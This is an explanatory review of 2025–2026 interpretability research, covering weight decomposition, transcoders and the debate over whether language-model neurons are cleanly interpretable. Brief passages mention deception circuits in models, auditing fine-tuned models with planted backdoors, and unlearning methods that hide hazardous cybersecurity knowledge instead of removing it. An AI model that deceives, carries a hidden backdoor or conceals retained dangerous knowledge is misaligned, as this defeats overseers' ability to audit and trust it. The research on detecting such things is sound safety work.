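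The team started with 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were used, with an average of 205 needed on each token. The original model's prediction loss was 2.71. The loss rose to 2.84 with random masks and to 2.94 when the team kept only the subcomponents with an importance above zero. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training. So the subcomponents kept on each token reproduce much of the model's behaviour but miss a good deal of what it learned late in training.

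### Attention and a missing crown

Weight decomposition applies to attention layers as it does to MLP layers. In the second layer, one subcomponent of the query weights and one of the key weights together make tokens attend to the tokens just before them. Both span several attention heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply, while removing any other query subcomponent made little difference. Researchers had usually studied this behaviour one head at a time, but these results are good evidence that the model spreads it over several.

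The team also traced how the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost", with a probability of 0.586. In one path, attention carries information about femaleness from "princess" to "lost". Another path starts from the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun like "her" more likely.

A search for a small set of subcomponents that could produce the answer found six, and using only these raised the probability of "her" to 0.895. When the second optimiser could switch the other subcomponents partly on, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that allowed for such masks kept 150 subcomponents, but the probability was still only 0.443 when the optimiser chose the mask for the rest. The six are enough to produce "her" on their own, but they leave out whatever normally suppresses the alternatives.

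Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the published work on finding small circuits by deleting everything else. The inference seems reasonable, but they tested it only on their own model and a few prompts.

### Comparison with transcoders

The same study trained transcoders on the same model and replaced all four MLP layers at once. For a given number of active parts, VPD raised the loss less than ordinary transcoders did, under three ways of counting parts. The comparison favours VPD because VPD trains on the model's final output, while ordinary transcoders train on each layer's activations.

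When the team trained transcoders on the final output too, the advantage disappeared. When each transcoder received the original model's residual stream, as in training, the best ones with 16 active features per layer raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. But when they received a stream that contained the errors of earlier replacements, they raised it by 2.9 to 3.5. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every arrangement. The transcoders had apparently learned to work in the arrangement used in training instead of copying what each layer does.

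VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as ordinary transcoder features in a test where a language model had to spot the one example that did not activate a given subcomponent or feature. The team ignored importances below 0.1 in this test.

They also tested for feature splitting by running VPD with between half and four times the usual number of subcomponents available. By the measure they used for this test, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in proportion to the dictionary's size. A further test is less convincing because VPD's subcomponents vary a lot from run to run. Only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest decomposition had more than one close match in the largest, compared with 57% of transcoder features, but many of the subcomponents may have had no close match at all.

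That variation is itself a problem. Between runs with different random seeds, the average best similarity was 0.48 for the directions that subcomponents write and 0.52 for those they read. Ordinary single-layer transcoders scored 0.81, though those trained on the final output scored only 0.44. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that a network may have many equally valid decompositions, since many settings of its weights produce the same behaviour. This may be true, but it weakens the original promise of finding a single set of mechanisms that the network uses. VPD does no better than autoencoders by the standard that critics applied to them.

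### Other objections

VPD withstands only a limited search for bad masks. Twenty steps of the search moved the model's predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83, and 320 steps moved them by 40, which ruined them. The team want more robustness than this but argue that perfect robustness would be a mistake. In superposition, the noise from unused mechanisms mostly cancels, but an unrestricted search could keep only the noise of one sign, so that even a correct decomposition would fail. They therefore make the search use the same masks for many texts when they evaluate a decomposition. They don't know how much robustness is enough.

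A commenter on *[Linkpost] Interpreting Language Model Parameters* raised a different worry. The method looks for parts that matter on few tokens, but the circuits most worth understanding, such as those behind a model's attempts to deceive, might be active much of the time. A reply in the thread cited the two subcomponents for attending to recent tokens, which the method found even though they are needed on nearly every token. The reply also acknowledged that VPD would have trouble separating several circuits in one layer that are all in use all the time. The example answers only part of the objection, because attending to recent tokens is much simpler than deception.

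The traced paths are also only partial explanations. They show how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a particular prompt, as measured with gradients, but not what the nonlinear functions between them compute.

### Editing and larger models

If the parts are real, changing one should change one behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues picked a subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons and changed the direction it writes, so that the model would complete them as surprised faces, such as ":o". The edit worked, with some side effects. They compared it with LoRA, a standard way to fine-tune a model by training a small addition to its weights. With 947 training examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the manual edit. With 10, LoRA did better than the manual edit on the text around emoticons but worse on text in general. The example, which the team call cherry-picked,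 is modest evidence for manual editing when labelled examples are scarce.

A follow-up post, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, reports destroying a 67-million-parameter model's ability to predict German by fine-tuning a single number. The value of this control depends on how well the model's other abilities survive.

The authors wrote in their post that the approach was more or less ready for models people care about, but decomposing a large model completely would take a vast amount of computation. In a 2026 conference paper, *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey propose decomposing only the parts of a model used on a chosen set of inputs. Everything else stays together in one large component. They tested this on toy networks and on language models trained on the Pile. From a four-block transformer, they extracted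 a smaller model that handles only CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages.

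## The return to single neurons in 2026

Autoencoders, transcoders and weight decomposition all replace a network's neurons with parts learned in a second round of training. That extra training makes sense only if the neurons are too tangled to study directly, and in 2026 several researchers argued that they are not. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features. They used the neurons to trace which parts of a model cause its answers.

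The idea reached a much wider audience in October, when Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In it he disputed "Zoom In", a 2020 study he had co-written that made polysemantic neurons well known.

### The old evidence from InceptionV1

"Zoom In" introduced superposition with a circuit that Olah and Cammarata had found in 2019 in InceptionV1, an image classifier. A car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and they thought the network was storing it in a combination of those neurons so that later neurons could read it back out. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that the circuit was ordinary generalisation and composition. It was the only example they published, and he knows of no other.

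He has also changed his mind about the neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and now thinks it responds to a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Olah and colleagues had looked for a shared shape at the time, but the images they generated showed separate parts of cats and cars. A common V could explain why training produced one neuron that responds to both, but the neuron's value alone still wouldn't give a later layer enough information to distinguish a cat from a car.

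The last layer of InceptionV1 was the worst, with almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames the network's design, which made its later layers overflow, and weak interpretability tools, which made the result look even messier. He retrained the network with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions had coarser neurons, but these did not combine unrelated things. For example, a small version had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars.

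This is his best evidence, because if the tangle disappears without adding neurons, a shortage of neurons can't explain it. But "easy to interpret" is his own judgement, and the last layer of a classifier is a favourable place to look. In the original network, that layer has 1,024 channels just before a choice among about 1,000 classes, so there is little reason for features to be packed together.

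The original network's early layers also had polysemantic neurons, which overflow in the late layers doesn't explain. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found that autoencoders could split some of these neurons into more monosemantic parts. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* similarly found that the principal components of AlexNet, another early photograph classifier, gave more complete and more understandable explanations than its neurons. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet is older than the improvements he credits, so it is weak evidence about modern networks.

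### How a gated neuron works

His claims about language models depend on a change in the neurons themselves. A ReLU neuron is either off or positive, so it either adds its fixed output vector $w$ to the residual stream or adds nothing. Most recent language models use gated neurons instead, usually of a type called SwiGLU. A gated neuron takes two readings of the incoming vector $x$ and multiplies them, after passing one through a smooth relative of the ReLU called SiLU:

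$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{up}} \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The neuron then adds $a\,w$ to the residual stream. SiLU is close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive, and it never falls below about −0.28 when $z$ is negative.

| Gate reading | Up reading | Activation $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 |
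| −3 | −2 | 0.28 |

The gate reading mostly determines whether the neuron does anything, and when the gate is open, the up reading determines the sign. The same neuron can therefore add $w$ on some inputs and $-w$ on others, and the two kinds of input may have nothing in common. Pooling them makes the neuron appear to have at least two meanings.

Ignoring the sign can also hide what a neuron does. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that pushes the model toward the word "John", both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds $-w$. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

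### The 90% estimate

Cammarata calls each sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, a pole and counts the two separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he and his colleagues estimate that roughly 90% of poles have a single main job, though many also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% combine two related jobs, and the remaining 2 to 4% are still unexplained. They found similar results in larger models, including Kimi K3. In 2023, the automated scoring project he had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, the tools and the definition of a unit have all changed since then, so the two figures don't show how much more interpretable neurons have become.

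The estimate also depends on how much weak activity is counted. One neuron is strongly active on text about the *Titanic* and weakly active on text about other voyages and steam engines. An auditing tool described this neuron as having unrelated roles because it used only the preceding text and missed that "boat" often came next. In the samples Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activity was counted. He warns against treating any of these percentages as precise.

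He thinks most of the remaining apparent mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalisation. A neuron starts by detecting one pattern, then extends to related patterns during training. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Without the training history, "iy" and "do it yourself" would look like an arbitrary pair.

But a chain of small steps can connect almost any two things, so a rater who accepts such chains may rarely find a true mixture. Tracking the neuron during training helps guard against this because it shows whether the intermediate steps occurred. For a finished model with no saved training history, a fair test would also have to give raters contexts from different neurons, to measure how often they find a link that isn't there.

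Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, but Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that it is little more than a hunch.

### Pruning weak activity

On November 10, Goodfire published a technical companion to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each MLP layer consists of many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. One further expert processes every token.

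In each layer, the experts that the router picks for a token have 4,096 neurons in total. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. If that holds generally, a description that fits only a neuron's strong activations covers most of its influence.

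These figures come from one model, and the pruning excluded the shared expert. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counted the shared expert too and found that the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed for the same loss to 12%, so the original result holds in a weaker form.

inneratom-ai then measured 23 open models, asking how many neurons each has to keep per token to hold the rise in loss at 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary models without experts, larger models needed a smaller share. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000. Someone trying to account for a single prediction would have more to explain in the larger model, even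 if every neuron had a perfect label.

The router may also partly explain why the neurons look clean. It sends each expert a selected group of tokens, so the expert's neurons look selective partly because those tokens vary little. In two mixture-of-experts models, grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai hasn't repeated this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

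Pruning provides little evidence about whether a layer uses superposition. Superposition works only when few features are active at once, so a layer that used it could also have mostly weak activations. The 320 neurons left after pruning might each represent one feature, or they might represent several hundred features in combination.

### Sorting a neuron's uses into modes

To find out what the strong activations are for, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output. They repeated this on many inputs and clustered the results. Each cluster is a mode, a way the rest of the network uses the neuron. Two texts that look unrelated belong to the same mode if the same connections are active in both.

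Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. The rest had a few modes. One neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Clustering needs a control, because a method that merges groups too readily will find few modes in any data. If arbitrary mixtures of neurons had as few modes as single neurons, the low count could be due to the clustering method rather than the neurons. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in this part of the study, and they sum up the analysis by calling neurons atomic units of computation.

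### Testing the written descriptions

AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each. Tigges and colleagues then used the descriptions for several kinds of prediction. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text seldom contains the near misses that expose a wrong description, as Huang and colleagues showed for the 2023 scores.

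In the second, more demanding test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activity token by token, and the simulated values replaced the real ones. This undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, relative to the most that any such replacement could undo. For example, if the best possible replacement could undo 80% of the damage, the simulated values would undo about 58% of it.

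Agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. That is hard to do with a description that only happens to fit the examples, though it tests the description only at high activations.

### What a neuron adds to the output

Modes still partly depend on what makes a neuron fire. In two posts on November 23, Shone and Dunlap instead studied the vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream. They read these vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) had introduced the lens in July to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. The lens is a fixed linear map for each layer, made by averaging Jacobians over many token positions.

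Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The John neuron fires in two unrelated contexts but adds "John" in both.

Part of this consistency is automatic, because a neuron has only one output vector and so pushes in the same direction every time it fires with a given sign. Shone and Dunlap had to establish that the vector itself usually has one meaning, and this depends on the lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that very noisy gradients at some token positions spoil the lens's average, and they offer an improved version. The lens also shows only what can become words, so it could miss a second function that changes where later layers attend, as some autoencoder features do.

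Shone and Dunlap also answer two objections to neurons. One is that the representation of a concept may change between layers. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. The other is that facts are spread over many neurons. They agree that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact, so a distributed fact can still be readable.

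### Detecting harmful text and steering

The second post compares neurons with trained tools. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked neurons using the examples that activated them most strongly, their automated descriptions and the lens. The selection needed no labelled examples or further training. Shone and Dunlap found that these neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons worked about as well as trained methods for steering, which means adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream.

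Autoencoder features had performed similarly against linear probes, so neurons offer a similar tool without the need to train a dictionary. But a few suitable neurons among hundreds of thousands are enough to produce these results, so they are weak evidence about a typical neuron.

Another practical advantage of neurons is that each one in a fine-tuned model has an obvious counterpart in the original. Shone and Dunlap compared the two versions neuron by neuron for models that researchers had given hidden behaviours, such as a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when its input contains a trigger. The comparison helped an auditor find the behaviours. They also examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

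### Which results contradict superposition

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition. For example, a layer with two neurons and two features could store the features at 45 degrees to the axes. Both neurons would then respond to both features, even though there are no more features than dimensions.

The John neuron fires for any question whose answer is "John". It is polysemantic by the 2020 definition, which concerned inputs, but has a single function by the new one, which concerns outputs. Shone and Dunlap's measure is arguably more useful for explaining a model's behaviour, but adopting it reclassifies the neuron only by changing the definition. The neuron was never evidence of superposition, because it represents only one answer.

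The smallest toy model of Elhage and colleagues stored two features in one dimension by giving them opposite signs, which they called superposition. A gated neuron does the same if it has one function when positive and an unrelated one when negative. Cammarata counts the two sides of such a neuron separately, as two clean poles, so the 90% estimate is compatible with a layer that holds up to twice as many features as it has neurons.

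Other results do count against superposition among MLP neurons. If a layer held many times more features than neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons, a typical output vector would be a mixture of several unrelated features. Shone and Dunlap rarely found such mixtures. Superposition should also have led Cammarata's small vision networks to pack unrelated things together as they ran out of capacity, but he reports that they didn't.

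None of this rules out superposition in the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition there but not among the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference and partly because the residual stream needs compression much more. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, each of the 32 layers has 14,336 neurons, so about 459,000 neuron output vectors share a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. Many of these vectors may mean nearly the same thing, but if even one in fifty stood for a separate concept, there would be more than twice as many concepts as dimensions.

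The challenge is therefore strongest for autoencoders trained on MLP activations, such as those for the one-layer transformer. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 describe the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own. One could try to describe it with the output vectors of the MLP neurons, but attention layers also write to it.

Studying neurons one at a time also misses what the model represents with combinations of neurons. In the one-layer transformer of 2023, no single neuron stood for Arabic script, but the model could tell Arabic from other languages by using many neurons together. That model was tiny. Larger models may have a neuron for Arabic, but they presumably still use combinations to represent rarer things. Cammarata acknowledges that it is still unclear how much combinations matter.

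### Unusual text and the larger goal

All these percentages also depend on the text that researchers run through the model. testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that Goodfire's choice of prompts and documents is crucial, because interpretability is supposed to help with unexpected behaviour. The post asks for tests on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. A neuron could have a different function in these cases than in ordinary web text.

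The objection applies equally to autoencoders, which learn their dictionaries from a sample of text. It is more serious for the claim that 90% of poles have one main job than for the John neuron, whose output vector is the same whatever the text. testingthewaters also proposes the standard that an explanation should predict a model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. The tests in which descriptions predict a neuron's activity don't test whether an explanation meets that standard.

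Other critics doubt that readable neurons would change much. Neel Nanda finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the big picture. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression, and estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. His figure and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, because labelling most neurons doesn't explain how hundreds of thousands of them produce an answer together. Cammarata himself says his findings are not a full solution.
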